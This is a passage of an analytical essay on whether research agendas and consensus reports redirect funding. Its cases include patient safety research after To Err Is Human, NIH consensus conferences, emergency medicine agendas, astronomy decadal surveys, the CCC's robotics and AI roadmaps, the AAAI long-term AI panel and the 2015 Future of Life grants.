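Liang, Miao and colleagues, in *Leveraging Patient Safety Research* (2019), followed federal grants for 15 years after the report. Out of 1.2 million projects from 1995 to 2014, they identified 3,358 on patient safety. Their model implies that the number of these grants rose about 3.6-fold around the time of the report and then grew by about 4% a year. The number rose by another 17% in 2009, when an economic stimulus law gave research agencies extra money, and then stayed roughly level, so the increase lasted longer than the original appropriation.

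Liang and colleagues counted a project if its title, abstract or index terms contained phrases such as "medical errors", and nobody read the projects to check. Human indexers assigned the index terms until fiscal year 2008, when software took over, so the rise in 2009 may partly reflect the new indexing. The first break in the model is in 1999, so it can't separate the report's effect on grants from that of the appropriation a year later.

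They estimate that patient safety publications were growing by 8.6% a quarter before the report and jumped by only 12% when it came out, whereas the 2006 evaluation estimated 3% growth and a 64% jump. Growth of 8.6% a quarter would multiply publications by more than five in five years, so even the near-tripling that the earlier team found would look like a slowdown. The earlier estimates are probably more reliable, because that team read the abstracts and Liang and colleagues searched only by index headings. Still, two reasonable-looking analyses of much the same literature differ on whether the report had a large immediate effect on it.

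St.Pierre, Grawe and colleagues (2022), in *20 years after To Err Is Human*, found 20,494 documents from 2000 to 2019 that cited the report. Most of the research came from North America. Many authors probably cited the report only for its estimate of deaths. But even if it had a major influence on only a fifth of these documents, roughly the share that Teplitskiy and colleagues estimate for very highly cited works, that would be about 4,100 documents, far more than most research agendas could plausibly influence.

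These papers did not closely follow the committee's priorities. St.Pierre and colleagues found less research than they expected on incident reporting and the systems approach, which were both central to the report. The shortage of work on reporting is surprising, since AHRQ had spent about half its first $50 million on it. Other scientists may not continue a line of research that a funder starts.

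St.Pierre and colleagues also argue that the report narrowed the discussion of patient safety by favouring the psychologist James Reason's theory of error over other, equally valid theories. Critics of consensus fear this kind of harm. However, the field was so small before 1999 that it is hard to know how varied it would otherwise have become, and a shared theory may have helped newcomers get started.

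### Did the report bring the money?

A defender of the leading view can reply that it is a mistake to adjust for the appropriation. If Congress provided the money because of the report, then the awards and the studies they paid for are part of the report's effect. Treating the money as a separate cause would leave out the main way the report influenced research.

Several sources close to the events link Congress's involvement to the report. Leape and Berwick write that Congress was responding to the committee's recommendation. AHRQ wrote in 2001 that Congress had ordered the projects as part of the government's response to the report. In *Patient Safety*, a briefing for members of Congress, Redhead (2003) also traces their interest in the subject to the report. Leape and AHRQ had reasons to emphasise the report's importance, but Redhead, an analyst at Congress's research service, had less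 reason to do so.

Part of the government's response had begun before the report's release on 29 November 1999, though. The president signed the law that required AHRQ to study medical errors a week after the release, on 6 December, but the Senate had passed the final bill on 3 November and the House on 18 November, according to the legislative history of the *Healthcare Research and Quality Act of 1999*. Senator Bill Frist told the Senate that he had introduced the first version in June 1998, according to the Congressional Record's *Healthcare Research and Quality Act of 1999* (1999). By September 1999 the House version had a section called "Reducing errors in medicine". In its report on that bill, *Health Research and Quality Act of 1999* (1999), the House Committee on Commerce cited growing public concern about errors and an earlier study by Leape and colleagues of more than 30,000 hospital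 patients. AHRQ had also been preparing its $2 million call for proposals since early 1999.

So Congress had already decided that AHRQ should study medical errors, but it had not decided to spend much on them. The case that the report made a difference is much stronger for the funding. Eisenberg appeared before the Senate subcommittee responsible for the agency's budget on 13 December, according to the Pink Sheet's *Medical Error Reduction Effort Will Be Led Initially By AHRQ (Formerly AHCPR)*. The agency then cited the report in its budget request, and Congress approved $50 million, more than the report had proposed for the first year. Without the report, AHRQ would probably have started with a few small projects and expanded slowly, so most of that money can reasonably count as an effect of the report.

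This still fits the conditional view better than the leading view, because the large increase in awards came only after Congress had committed the money. The report's timing was also fortunate. In the mid-1990s House Republicans had tried to eliminate the agency's funding after surgeons objected to its guideline on back pain. By 1999 Eisenberg and the agency's previous director had rebuilt its support in Congress, and a group of federal agencies that Eisenberg led had done enough planning to propose more than 100 actions within about two months of the report. If the committee had published the same report in 1995, it would have been asking Congress to fund an agency that many members wanted to close.

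Awards did not change significantly in fiscal 2000, but this is only weak evidence against the leading view. The fiscal year began in October 1999, before the report came out, and ended ten months after its release. A scientist who read the report in December and applied for an ordinary grant was unlikely to receive it by the following September. Congress acted so quickly that nobody can tell whether ordinary grants would have followed without its action.

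The case is also unusual because people remember it for its success. Ten years later, the physician Robert Wachter noted on the Society of Hospital Medicine's blog that people still called it "The IOM Report", although the Institute of Medicine had published 526 reports since. An estimate of what a typical report achieves would have to include those as well.

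## Whether funding follows, and when

Congress provided new money for patient safety within about a year of the publication of *To Err Is Human*. Most consensus statements bring no new money, so the topics they recommend must compete for what funders already spread across many subjects. Two studies directly tested whether grants followed these more typical statements. One examined NIH's consensus conferences, and the other examined a professional society's research agendas.

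### Six NIH conferences

In *Impact of the National Institutes of Health Consensus Development Program*, Portnoy, Miller and colleagues (2007) examined six conferences held between 1998 and 2001. They searched government databases for the three years before and the three years after each conference, counting the funding calls and notices NIH issued on the topic and the R01s it awarded (its standard grants for projects that scientists propose). The combined total rose for five topics and stayed the same for the sixth.

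They also asked staff at the sponsoring institutes which new research initiatives had come out of the conferences. When they counted only the initiatives staff named, activity rose for two of the six topics.

The second count comes closer to measuring redirection, because institute staff had to link the initiative to the conference. But it depends on what staff remembered and whether they replied, and Portnoy and colleagues wanted fuller participation from the institutes in any future evaluation. The count of two may therefore be too low. It could also be too high, since institutes sponsored conferences on subjects that already interested them, and staff might credit a conference with a programme that the institute would have launched anyway.

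A bigger problem with the first count is that Congress almost doubled NIH's budget between fiscal years 1998 and 2003, from $13.7 billion to $27.1 billion (Johnson, 2013, *Brief History of NIH Funding*). All six conferences took place during or just before this boom, so NIH had much more money in the years after each one than in the years before. The table compares the three fiscal years before a conference with the three after it, using Johnson's budget figures and the award counts that NIH (2006) published in answer to questions about the boom.

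| Year of conference | Growth in NIH budget | Growth after inflation | Growth in number of R01 awards |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1998 | 50% | 32% | 19% |
| 1999 | 61% | 41% | 16% |
| 2000 | 68% | 47% | 9% |
| 2001 | 66% | 45% | 5% |

The number of R01 awards grew much less than the budget, partly because NIH put a growing share of its money into other kinds of grant. A topic that kept the same share of R01s would have gained between 5% and 19%. If Portnoy and colleagues had counted only grants, the budget boom would explain only small increases.

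NIH issued 99 requests for applications (calls with money set aside for a particular subject) in fiscal 1996, roughly 185 in 1999 and 236 in 2003. A topic with no conference could therefore easily have had twice as many calls in the later period.

An increase in funding for five of the six topics is therefore not very surprising. If the boom alone gave each topic a 70% chance of an increase, five or more would rise about 42% of the time even if the conferences had no effect. The 70% is a guess, but some figure well above 50% seems right for an agency growing this fast.

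NIH issued more calls, but it did not steer much more of its money through them. Research project grants awarded in response to such calls took 10.8% of its research grant spending in 1995 and 11.5% in 2005. Portnoy and colleagues counted announcements and awards rather than dollars, so a notice with no money attached added as much to a topic's total as a large grant.

For later conferences, the bias would be in the opposite direction, because NIH's budget failed to keep up with the cost of research after 2003. NIH had about 10% less purchasing power in the three years after a 2006 conference than in the three years before it, so the same method would have made the programme look worse than it was. An evaluator could avoid both errors by dividing each topic's count by NIH's total for the year, as the evaluators of patient safety research did.

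### Eleven conferences in emergency medicine

The Society for Academic Emergency Medicine provides the closest thing to a direct test of a professional society's agendas. Starting in 2000, its journal, *Academic Emergency Medicine*, held a one-day conference each year to write a research agenda on a chosen subject, and devoted an issue to the results. The first conference, on errors in emergency medicine, was a response to *To Err Is Human*. Later ones covered subjects such as disparities in care, simulation and the ethics of research on resuscitation. The organisers hoped that the agendas would give members ideas for studies and strengthen their grant applications.

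Nishijima, Dinh and colleagues (2014), in *Quantifying Federal Funding and Scholarly Output Related to the Academic Emergency Medicine*, looked up the federal grants that everyone who wrote for the eleven conference issues from 2000 to 2010 had received from the year of the conference onwards. Of 852 authors, 137 (16%) had received grants, for 318 projects worth $329 million, including projects unrelated to the conference's topic. Two coders judged which projects were related. The median conference had 22 related projects, worth $20.5 million, and the number of related projects ranged from 10 to 97.

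Nishijima and colleagues did not count the grants that the same authors held before the conferences, so it is unclear whether the authors' funding went up. They also had no comparison group, such as emergency physicians with similar records who did not take part. They acknowledge that they can't establish causation.

A comparison group matters here because the authors were not typical. The journal invited original papers from researchers who already worked on the subject, partly to show others what could be done, and specialists tend to win grants in their subject. SAEM's *Strategic Goals for Emergency Medicine NIH Funding*, the society's own tally, reports that 1.7% of emergency medicine faculty at medical schools led NIH-funded projects in 2021. The 16% covers more agencies and up to twelve years, so the two figures are not directly comparable, but the gap is wide enough to suggest that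 the conferences attracted people who were already good at winning grants.

Some of the grants probably predate the agendas. The federal fiscal year ends in September, and nearly all the conference issues came out in November, so a search that starts with the year of the conference will include grants awarded before the issue appeared. It can also include older projects that were still receiving money, and Nishijima and colleagues do not mention excluding these.

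Their figures for individual conferences add to this suspicion. If the agendas had generated grants, the older conferences should have accumulated more of them by the August 2012 search. The first five conferences, from 2000 to 2004, had between eight and twelve years, and the last five had between two and six. Yet both groups had about one related project for every three authors. The later group's rate depends heavily on the 2009 conference, on public health in the emergency department, whose authors had 97 related projects less than three years later. Without that conference, the later group had about one project for every five authors. But so many projects are hard to attribute to such a recent conference, particularly as the 2009 stimulus law had just given NIH an extra $10.4 billion to spend over two years.

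Deciding which projects counted as related also required judgement. The two coders disagreed about 50 projects, and a third person ruled that 32 of these were related. The coders' kappa, a measure of agreement beyond chance, was 0.6, where 0 is no better than chance and 1 is perfect agreement. Nishijima and colleagues call this fair. If the coders coded each of the 318 projects once, they agreed on about 84% of them, and the kappa implies that chance alone would have produced agreement on about 61%. Their disagreement matters less than the missing baseline, because excluding all 32 disputed projects would reduce the number of related ones by only about a tenth.

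Several of the evaluators had reasons to want a good result. One was the journal's editor-in-chief, another was a senior associate editor, and three served on a subcommittee of the society's research committee. The founder of the conferences reviewed the article for them. They disclosed all this and explained that the evaluation was needed because each conference cost about $60,000 to $100,000, registration fees covered only 15% to 30% of the money needed, and the society's board had begun to question whether to continue. Nishijima and colleagues concluded that their data showed the conferences' value and would help raise outside money for more of them.

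The conferences may still have been a bargain for the society. Eleven of them cost about $1.1 million at most, so they would have paid for themselves if they had brought in even 1% of the $329 million. But when an agenda led to a grant for an emergency physician, some other applicant didn't get that money, so medical research as a whole gained only if the emergency physician's project was better.

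Neither study supports a confident claim that funding followed the statements, though neither rules it out. Both teams counted grants on the relevant subjects but did not establish how many would have been awarded without the statements. Portnoy and colleagues did not account for the agency's growth, and Nishijima and colleagues had almost no baseline for comparison.

### How a ranking in astronomy becomes a budget

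Even an NIH panel with an excellent agenda had no specific budget line to target. Congress normally divides the agency's money among its institutes and lets them choose subjects, according to the Congressional Research Service's *National Institutes of Health (NIH) Funding* (2026). It does specify amounts for some subjects, including Alzheimer's disease. Anyone who wants more research on a less prominent subject has to persuade an institute.

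American astronomers have a more direct route to funding. Every ten years the National Academies convene a committee of scientists to rank the telescopes and space missions the government should pay for. Like *To Err Is Human*, these decadal surveys come from an academy body. They differ from most research agendas in that the funder has promised beforehand to consider them.

The process begins with the U.S. Code, which requires NASA to commission the surveys periodically for Earth science and aeronautics as well as space science. It also calls for independent estimates, where possible, of each mission's lifetime cost and technical readiness.

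The committee then collects proposals. For the 2010 survey, *New Worlds, New Horizons in Astronomy and Astrophysics*, it asked for information about possible projects in two rounds and sent a selection to independent assessors, who estimated costs and judged technical risks and schedules. It ranked the large and medium-sized projects but not the small ones. Ranking costed projects forces the committee to make choices that it could avoid by listing interesting questions. If it puts one telescope first, the supporters of another will probably have to wait ten years.

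The ranking next goes to the agencies. Under a law passed in October 2010, U.S. Code's *Decadal results*, NASA "shall take into account" the current surveys when submitting the president's budget request to Congress, but it does not have to follow them. Politicians often speak as though it does. In 2017 Jim Bridenstine, the nominee to run NASA, told senators that "we need to follow the decadals", according to Aerospace America's *National Academies to release Earth science decadal survey*. Congress was debating cuts the president had proposed to NASA's budget at the time.

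Congress decides what to fund and can also instruct the agencies. Halfway through the decade, a separate committee checks what has happened. Will Thomas of the American Institute of Physics notes that this committee cannot change the survey's priorities, which makes it harder for scientists who lost the original argument to reopen it.

The 2010 survey ranked four large space activities in this order: WFIRST, a telescope for studying planets around other stars and the expansion of the universe; more money for the Explorer programme of smaller missions; LISA, a gravitational-wave detector; and an X-ray observatory. Its top choice on the ground was the Large Synoptic Survey Telescope. The National Academies' midterm review, *New Worlds, New Horizons* (2016), describes the two top choices as having low technical risk and fairly broad scientific uses.

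By the time of that review, NASA was pursuing WFIRST with a different design from the one the survey had proposed. A National Academies briefing lists a 2.4-metre mirror and a coronagraph, which blocks a star's light so that astronomers can see planets near it. The reviewers worried about the cost. NASA had also carried out fewer Explorer projects than the survey recommended. *New Worlds New Horizons* (Hewitt, 2019), a later presentation by the review's chair, records a plan for four Explorer calls a decade.

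LISA fared worst of the three. The American project had dissolved, and the European plan that remained was much less capable than the mission the survey had ranked. The timing was awkward because the review counted the first detection of gravitational waves among the decade's great advances. *Midterm Assessment of Astrophysics Decadal Survey Released* (Fienberg, 2016) reports the reviewers' overall verdict that unforeseen constraints had slowed progress towards some of the priorities.

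The outcome roughly matched the survey's ranking. The first choice went ahead, the second was partly carried out and the third was reduced, as one would expect if the ranking had guided the money. However, the committee put cheaper risks and broad usefulness near the top, and an agency choosing for itself might well have done the same. The committee also chose among projects that astronomers had already proposed, so any influence the survey had was on which of them survived.

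Thomas identifies a main theme of the midterm review: the top-ranked projects produced breakthroughs, but their rising cost put pressure on medium-sized projects. In ground-based astronomy, the reviewers warned that running three major new facilities would compromise American astronomers' ability to get scientific results from them. The survey had asked for a balance that included grants to individual researchers, and a funder can support the top-ranked projects but still lose that balance.

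A shortage of money does not always have this effect. According to SpaceNews, the midterm review of a 2013 survey in solar and space physics found that NASA and the other agencies had generally done a good job despite receiving less money than the survey had assumed. Both reviews came from the National Academies, which also run the surveys, so they may be somewhat favourable to the process.

Even successful projects take a long time. The next astronomy survey appeared in late 2021. In March 2026, notes for the National Academies' *Committee on Astronomy and Astrophysics Concluding Session* (2026) welcomed Congress's instruction to the National Science Foundation to take both American extremely large telescope projects to their final design phase. That phase comes before construction, and more than four years had already passed since the survey. The committee for the survey's midterm review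 was still forming in mid-2026, and its instructions, in the National Academies' *Review of Progress Toward the Decadal Survey Pathways to Discovery*, again forbid it to change the priorities. Portnoy and colleagues' three-year window, applied to this survey, would have closed in late 2024, before much of its effect could appear.

Astronomy is also a field where consensus statements are unusually likely to influence funding. A telescope that costs billions of dollars needs a government to pay for it, and astronomers who fail to agree on one may get none. A medical researcher with an unfashionable idea can apply to several institutes, charities and companies, and so loses much less by ignoring a committee.

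### The price of changing a scientist's mind

If a funder adopts a topic, scientists still have to take it up. In *The Elasticity of Science* (2020), the Harvard economist Kyle Myers tried to measure how much money that requires. He used NIH's requests for applications, whose numbers rose so quickly during the boom. Scientists can ignore these calls and send NIH their own proposals instead, so who responds, and how much money is on offer, gives some indication of what it takes to get them to take up a topic.

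Myers first needed to know how far each scientist would have to move. He compared the text of each call with the scientist's earlier papers, using an algorithm that the National Library of Medicine developed to find related articles. For two documents, a and b, it calculates

similarity(a, b) = sum over all topics of (weight of topic in a × weight of topic in b)

A topic gets a high weight if the document's terms often point to it and it is rare in the literature as a whole. So two papers that both mention dengue virus repeatedly will score much higher than two that both mention patients.

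In Myers's model, a scientist decides whether to apply by weighing the money an application is likely to bring in against the expense and effort of entering. The likely return depends on the money available, the number of rivals and how well the call fits the scientist's past work. Fit also affects the expense and effort, since an unfamiliar project may need new equipment and knowledge. A piece of laboratory equipment can easily cost more than $100,000.

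The model must include competing applicants because more funding attracts more of them. A scientist may see the available funding double and still not apply, expecting a lower chance of winning. An analyst who ignored competition would underestimate how much scientists care about money and overestimate the cost of redirecting them.

Myers used estimates of both effects to calculate that NIH would have to offer about four times as much funding, in expectation, to get scientists to accept a project one standard deviation less similar to their past work. An abstract of the 2018 working paper, quoted in Marginal Revolution's *The elasticity of science* (2018), gives the difference as $1 million a year. Together, the two figures imply a starting amount of about $330,000 a year.

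One standard deviation is a short distance. Myers illustrates it with a scientist whose latest paper tested Zika vaccines in rhesus monkeys. A close next project would be testing a dengue vaccine in the same animals, and an average one would be testing a DNA vaccine against a monkey relative of HIV. Moving the scientist from the dengue project to the DNA vaccine project takes the fourfold increase. All three projects are vaccine trials in monkeys, so a reader outside the field might not notice the change in direction.

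Whether scientists applied to a funding call depended much more on how well it fit their past work than on the money. *Nudging science in new directions* (2020), a summary from the journal's publisher, the American Economic Association, reports that being in the top 1% for similarity had about 100 times as much effect on applying as being at the 80th percentile. Most applicants to a call are therefore likely to be people whose work was already close to the subject.

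Myers's estimate of the price might be too high, because NIH staff told him that they used calls to fill gaps in what the agency was funding. Scientists may have been avoiding those subjects for reasons that his similarity measure misses, such as dull work or poor methods. But staff also responded to Congress, which tends to ask for research on diseases with active lobbies and good scientific prospects. Those calls would have been easier to fill, which would make his estimate too low. Even if the price is high, steering may be worthwhile, because Myers found that more productive scientists pursued these grants, which may more than offset the extra cost of targeted research.

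The estimate weakens the case for the leading view. A society's agenda offers a scientist prestige and perhaps a slightly better chance with reviewers, which seem unlikely to be worth as much as quadrupling a grant. But Myers measured what it takes to move a typical scientist a given distance from their existing research. An agenda could still influence people who already worked on related topics and were undecided about their next project, because they would need far less encouragement. The estimate also applies to people with established careers. Students have little past work to abandon, which may be why the patient safety appropriation funded training as well as studies.

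### Where funders get their topics

NIH's calls for applications give the conditional view some support, because scientists respond when a funder sets money aside for a subject. Between fiscal 1996 and 2003, the number of research project grant applications answering a call rose from 1,725 to 4,502, and their share of all such applications rose from 7% to 13%. NIH found that new applications had almost the same chance of success whether or not they answered a call, so easier funding alone does not explain the increase.

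It is much less clear that consensus statements supply the topics. When Myers asked the staff who managed the funding calls where the calls came from, they described political pressure and gaps in the agency's portfolio. Members of Congress write requests for research on particular diseases into the reports that accompany budget bills, and reinforce them by phone and in person. A congressional aide could quote a panel's agenda, or agency staff could use it to identify a gap. In either case the agenda would be one of several influences, and an evaluator would find it hard to isolate its effect.

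Staff also combine requests. During the Zika outbreak of 2016–17, Congress asked for research on the virus, and NIH included a Zika vaccine in a funding call for countermeasures against a long list of pathogens, including antibiotic-resistant bacteria. A scientist who answered the call might have worked on something quite different. If a request from Congress during an epidemic loses this much detail, a society's list of questions will probably lose more.

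This weakens the simplest form of the conditional view, in which a funder redirects a field by adopting a statement. Adoption can mean issuing a broad call for proposals that mostly attracts researchers from neighbouring areas, who then change their work only slightly. A funder that wants a larger change has to pay much more, keep paying, or bring in new people.

Astronomy supports a stronger version of the view, but there the funder was involved before the survey was written. NASA commissioned the survey under a law that required it to, and the committee knew before it met which agencies would read the result and what sort of budget they might have. The emergency physicians, by contrast, chose their own subjects and hoped that funders would be interested afterwards. When funding follows a statement, the funder may have made the important commitment before anyone wrote the statement.

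## The record of computing societies before 2025

The Computing Community Consortium (CCC) writes research agendas for American computer science and seeks funders for them. It is part of the Computing Research Association, whose members include university computing departments. The National Science Foundation (NSF), a government agency that funds academic research, has paid for the CCC since about 2007. The CCC's stated goal is to get researchers debating more ambitious problems, build consensus around "research visions", and work with funders to turn the best ones into programmes.

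The Computing Community Consortium (CCC) works with professional societies but isn't one itself. Its record is probably better than most societies could manage, because few of them have staff whose work includes visiting federal agencies. According to its slides, the CCC averaged about eight workshops a year over one three-year period. Researchers proposed some, the CCC's council started others, and agencies requested the rest. When an agency has requested a workshop, a grant programme on the same subject a year later is weak evidence that the workshop changed the agency's mind.

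### The robotics roadmap

The CCC's best-known success began with four workshops in 2008. Three covered robots in manufacturing, health care and services, and the fourth covered the technology that all three fields would need. More than 100 experts from universities and industry contributed to the resulting roadmap, published in May 2009. According to *The National Robotics Initiative* (Hicks and Simmons, 2019), the roadmap made an economic case for a national funding programme and noted that the European Union, Japan and Korea already had one.

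The Computing Research Association's *Turning Visions into Federal Programs*, by the CCC's director, Erwin Gianchandani, and its chair, Ed Lazowska, describes what happened next. The heads of the White House science and budget offices named robotics as a research priority for fiscal year 2012. In September 2010, five agencies invited small businesses to propose research on subjects such as robots for rehabilitation and for disarming explosives. The larger National Robotics Initiative followed in 2011 to develop robots that work beside people. Over its first five rounds, agencies gave 310 awards worth about $241 million to 490 researchers.

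*Congressional Briefing Marks the Fifth Anniversary of the National Robotics Initiative* (Wright, 2016), a post on the CCC's blog, calls the programme "a direct result" of the roadmap. This claim is more credible than most of its kind because the roadmap asked for a national programme, its authors took it to the officials who set priorities, and a programme appeared two years later. But the CCC was describing its own success in a post about a briefing for Congress, and a government worried about foreign competition might have paid for robotics anyway.

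The programme's central idea, the "corobot" (a robot that acts as a partner to people), also took shape after the roadmap came out. Hicks and Simmons trace it to 2010, partly from a draft white paper of that year, which they got from Henrik Christensen, the roboticist who had led the roadmap. Gianchandani and Lazowska credit Christensen's efforts for the government's interest. So the roadmap may have needed a persistent advocate as well as a funder, much as the Canadian guideline on caesareans needed respected local doctors.

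### Whether roboticists moved into new fields

Hicks and Simmons found 958 papers from 138 of the awards. Many of the other awards were too recent to have produced any, or only supplemented an existing grant. In these papers, 143 pairs of funded researchers were co-authors. Hicks and Simmons counted 31 of these pairs, about 22%, as new collaborations, because the two had never published together before and had never shared an institution on a joint paper. They consider this a fairly high rate, but they give no figure for robotics projects with other funding, and researchers often find new co-authors without any special programme.

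They also checked what the papers cited. For 26 awards, more than a quarter of the references were to a single field outside computer science, engineering and mathematics, such as medicine or neuroscience. Again, they did not compare this with other robotics research.

The analysis closest to a test of redirection asked whether the money led roboticists to publish in other fields. For each of nine fields, Hicks and Simmons fitted a model that amounts to

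log odds(paper is in the field) = year effect + author's usual tendency + author's funding effect × funded

"Funded" is 1 for a paper the Initiative paid for and 0 for any other paper by the same author. A positive funding effect means the author published in the field more often with the Initiative's money than without it. Many authors had positive estimates, and the largest were in decision science and psychology.

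The model for each field included only authors who already had at least one funded paper in that field, so it left out anyone who took the Initiative's money and went on publishing only in robotics journals. Selecting authors this way would tend to make the field's share of funded papers higher than its share of other papers, even if the money had no effect. The decision science model included 13 authors with 1,310 papers between them, of which 65 had the Initiative's funding and 26 were in decision science. If each author had exactly one funded paper in decision science and no two authors shared one, 13 of the 65 funded papers (20%) would be in the field, compared with 13 of the other 1,245 (1%).

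The evaluation therefore doesn't establish that grantees moved into new fields because of the Initiative. Simmons was a programme director at NSF at the time, and NSF paid for Hicks's fellowship, as they disclose. Hicks and Simmons weren't trying to measure the roadmap's effect, and they didn't compare the share of robotics research that concerned robots working with people before and after 2011. Such a comparison could help check the finding, from a CCC report cited by Wright, that the Initiative had made human-robot interaction "a first class concept in the field".

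Among the computing cases, the robotics case best supports the conditional view, because a funder adopted the agenda and funding followed. It remains uncertain how much that funding changed the research.

### The 2019 roadmap for AI

In 2018 and 2019 the CCC and AAAI brought together more than 100 researchers to plan two decades of American AI research. Gil and Selman (2019), in *A 20-Year Community Roadmap for Artificial Intelligence Research in the US*, set out three priorities: systems that combine different kinds of intelligence, better interaction between people and machines, and "self-aware" learning, which includes making systems robust and able to judge their own uncertainty. They also asked for national research centres, laboratories in places such as hospitals and schools, and a shared store of data and software. They did not want any of this to take money from existing AI grants,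 so they were asking for growth more than redirection within the field.

The roadmap appeared on 6 August 2019, and nine weeks later the National Science Foundation (NSF) invited proposals for national AI research institutes. The institutes clearly resembled the centres in the roadmap, but *National Artificial Intelligence (AI) Research Institutes* (NSF, 2019) shows that they were much smaller.

| | Centre proposed in the roadmap | Institute NSF offered to fund |
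|---|---|---|
| Length of funding | Ten years | Four to five years |
| Scale | About 100 faculty, 200 engineers and 500 students | Up to $4 million a year |
| Subjects | Long-term AI research, such as integrated intelligence, trust and responsibility | Trustworthy AI, foundations of machine learning, agriculture, education, chemistry, physics |

An annual budget of $4 million would be $5,000 per person if divided among the 800 people planned for each centre. Wright (2019) admitted in *New NSF Solicitation for National Artificial Intelligence (AI) Research Institutes!* on the CCC's blog that the institutes were "considerably less ambitious" than the centres, and suggested that they might be a down payment.

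Nine weeks is also too short for an agency to plan a programme with four other federal departments, so NSF must have started before the roadmap came out. The roadmap could still have had an influence, because NSF had helped to pay for it and NSF staff could have followed the discussions from the start. But Gianchandani, who by 2019 was acting head of NSF's computing directorate, did not give the roadmap the main credit. In his announcement, reproduced in UC Davis' *NSF news*, he mentioned a presidential order on AI from February and the government's updated research plan before saying that the programme came "on the heels of a recent community visioning effort". He had once run the CCC, so he is unlikely to have undervalued its work.

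The choice of subjects is also hard to trace. Under "Trustworthy AI", NSF asked for better ways to measure reliability and verify that a system is robust. Gil and Selman wanted something close to this, but so did many other people in 2019. The list also included agriculture, with the Department of Agriculture as a partner, and applicants on that theme had to name the department as their funder. A general plan for AI research had taken on the interests of the departments paying for it, as the Zika request did at NIH.

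NSF chose the first institutes in 2020, and the Computing Research Association's *NSF Advances Artificial Intelligence Research with New Nationwide Institutes* (2020) reminded readers of the roadmap's recommendation. The programme has lasted, and the National Science Foundation's *NSF announces $100 million investment in National Artificial Intelligence Research Institutes awards* presents a later round of five institutes and a central hub as in line with the White House AI Action Plan. NSF evidently finds it useful to connect its institutes to the current administration's policy, and a researchers' roadmap has less influence in Washington.

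Another recommendation took longer to carry out. In 2020 Congress passed a law creating a task force to plan a National AI Research Resource, which would give academics computing power and data. The Computing Community Consortium (2021) reports that it and its parent organisation gave "significant input" to the people drafting the law. Fei-Fei Li, who had helped to run the roadmap's workshops, joined the task force, and Gianchandani co-chaired it. A pilot opened in 2024, and the National Science Foundation's *NSF establishes operations center for the National Artificial Intelligence Research Resource* describes the move to a permanent service. Of the roadmap's recommendations, this one most closely matches something that now exists, though other people had also been complaining that academics lacked the computing power of large companies.

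### What outside reviewers made of the CCC

A panel of outside reviewers questioned the CCC's leaders at NSF in December 2019. The *Computing Community Consortium Reverse Site Visit Review Panel Report* (2019) highly praises the AI roadmap, which took only 13 months. The reviewers noted that the call for AI institutes already referred to the roadmap, and that the roadmap's leaders had briefed the White House science office, the military's research agency and congressional staff. They wanted the CCC to attempt something as large every two or three years.

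The reviewers were less happy with what happened after a typical workshop. The CCC had good procedures for producing reports but few for getting anyone to act on them. Its activities and budget did not include promoting the results to agencies and the press, and the reviewers called its 2018 communication plan "impractical to execute and poorly prioritized". They recommended that each project begin with a plan for follow-through, such as finding interested officials in advance. This is good advice if the conditional view is right, but following it would make a report's own influence harder to isolate.

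The reviewers thought the CCC was "correctly modest" about claiming credit for decisions that were "in the zeitgeist" anyway, although its blog had used the stronger phrase "a direct result" three years earlier. After 12 years, the CCC still had no systematic way to tell whether a workshop had worked. The reviewers suggested rating every workshop since 2017 as less successful, more successful or a "home run", and asking whether anything could have predicted the result. This review would cover the failures as well as robotics and AI.

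NSF gave the CCC another $5 million in January 2024, and the CCC promised a new evaluation strategy. Two months later, the CCC announced that Gregory Hager, its chair from 2014 to 2016, would become head of NSF's computing directorate. Moves like this between the two organisations make it easy for the CCC's ideas to reach a funder. They also mean that the same people may hold an idea before, during and after the workshop credited with producing it.

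### The AAAI panel of 2008–09

AAAI has less money and fewer government contacts than the CCC, so its first panel on the long-term future of AI better shows what a society's statement does by itself. Eric Horvitz, then AAAI's president, set up the panel in 2008. AAAI's page on the panel lists 25 members, nearly all prominent AI researchers. Most of them met in February 2009 at Asilomar in California, where molecular biologists had agreed on safety rules for genetic engineering in 1975.

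Horvitz and Selman (2009), in *AAAI Presidential Panel on Long-Term AI Futures*, summarise the findings. Most panellists doubted that there would be an "intelligence explosion", in which computers design ever more intelligent computers, or a large-scale loss of human control. They nevertheless wanted more research on understanding and verifying what complex systems might do, "to minimize unexpected outcomes". They also asked for work on these subjects:

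- protecting people's privacy with AI methods
- systems that can explain their reasoning and their uncertainties
- defences against malicious software that learns about its victims
- legal liability when an autonomous system does unforeseen damage
- machines that seem to have feelings

This was a perceptive list for 2009, but the panel didn't rank the topics, estimate what the research would cost or say who should pay for it. The interim report said that the final one had "not yet been issued", and AAAI's page still has only the chairs' report and slides from a briefing.

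The panel's main traceable result was another series of reports. Horvitz (2014), in *One Hundred Year Study on Artificial Intelligence*, says that the Stanford University study, known as AI100, had its roots in the AAAI panel. He lists topics for the study that include liability, criminal uses of AI and the verification of safe behaviour, and credits the panel with raising each of them. Grosz and Stone (2018), in *A Century Long Commitment to Assessing Artificial Intelligence and Its Impact*, likewise say that the impetus came from the many positive responses to the panel. Both had been on the panel, and they led the committee and the study group behind the first AI100 report.

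AI100 assesses AI about every five years but doesn't fund laboratories. Its first report, in 2016, covered life in North American cities up to 2030 and dealt with specialised systems, so it did little to pursue the AAAI panel's questions about control. It also warned that society was "underinvesting" in research on AI's social consequences. The panel had recommended more investment in research on ethical and legal questions, so seven years later at least some of the same people thought investment was still too low.

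Selman, the panel's other chair, had more reason than almost anyone to credit the panel for AI researchers' later increase in concern, but he credited progress in the technology. In his slides *Intelligence Explosion*, from about 2014, he recalls a general feeling in 2009 that there was "no high urgency for immediate action". He says many researchers had changed their minds five years later, mainly because machines were starting to see and hear.

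This counts against the leading view, but it doesn't fit Solomon's argument either, because the panel was early. Lomas's version of the following view fits best. The panel could even have discouraged research on loss of control. One of its groups suggested telling the public how unlikely the radical outcomes were, and a young researcher who was persuaded by this might have decided not to work on the problem.

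### The 2015 letter and its grants

In early 2015 a much larger group called for similar research by signing an open letter on making AI "robust and beneficial". The letter came from the Future of Life Institute, a Boston non-profit rather than a professional society. Nearly 7,000 people had signed it by the time AAAI's magazine printed it as *Research Priorities for Robust and Beneficial Artificial Intelligence* (2015).

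Elon Musk gave the Future of Life Institute $10 million after a conference in Puerto Rico in January 2015. The institute soon invited research proposals and published a document on research priorities alongside the invitation. Nearly 300 teams applied. Kumar (2015), in *New International Grants Program Jump-Starts Research to Ensure AI Remains Beneficial*, announced 37 winners, who would share about $7 million. Their projects included learning what people want by watching their behaviour, and making AI systems explain their decisions. Open Philanthropy, a grant-maker that added $1,186,000, described the competition as the first of its kind in the field.

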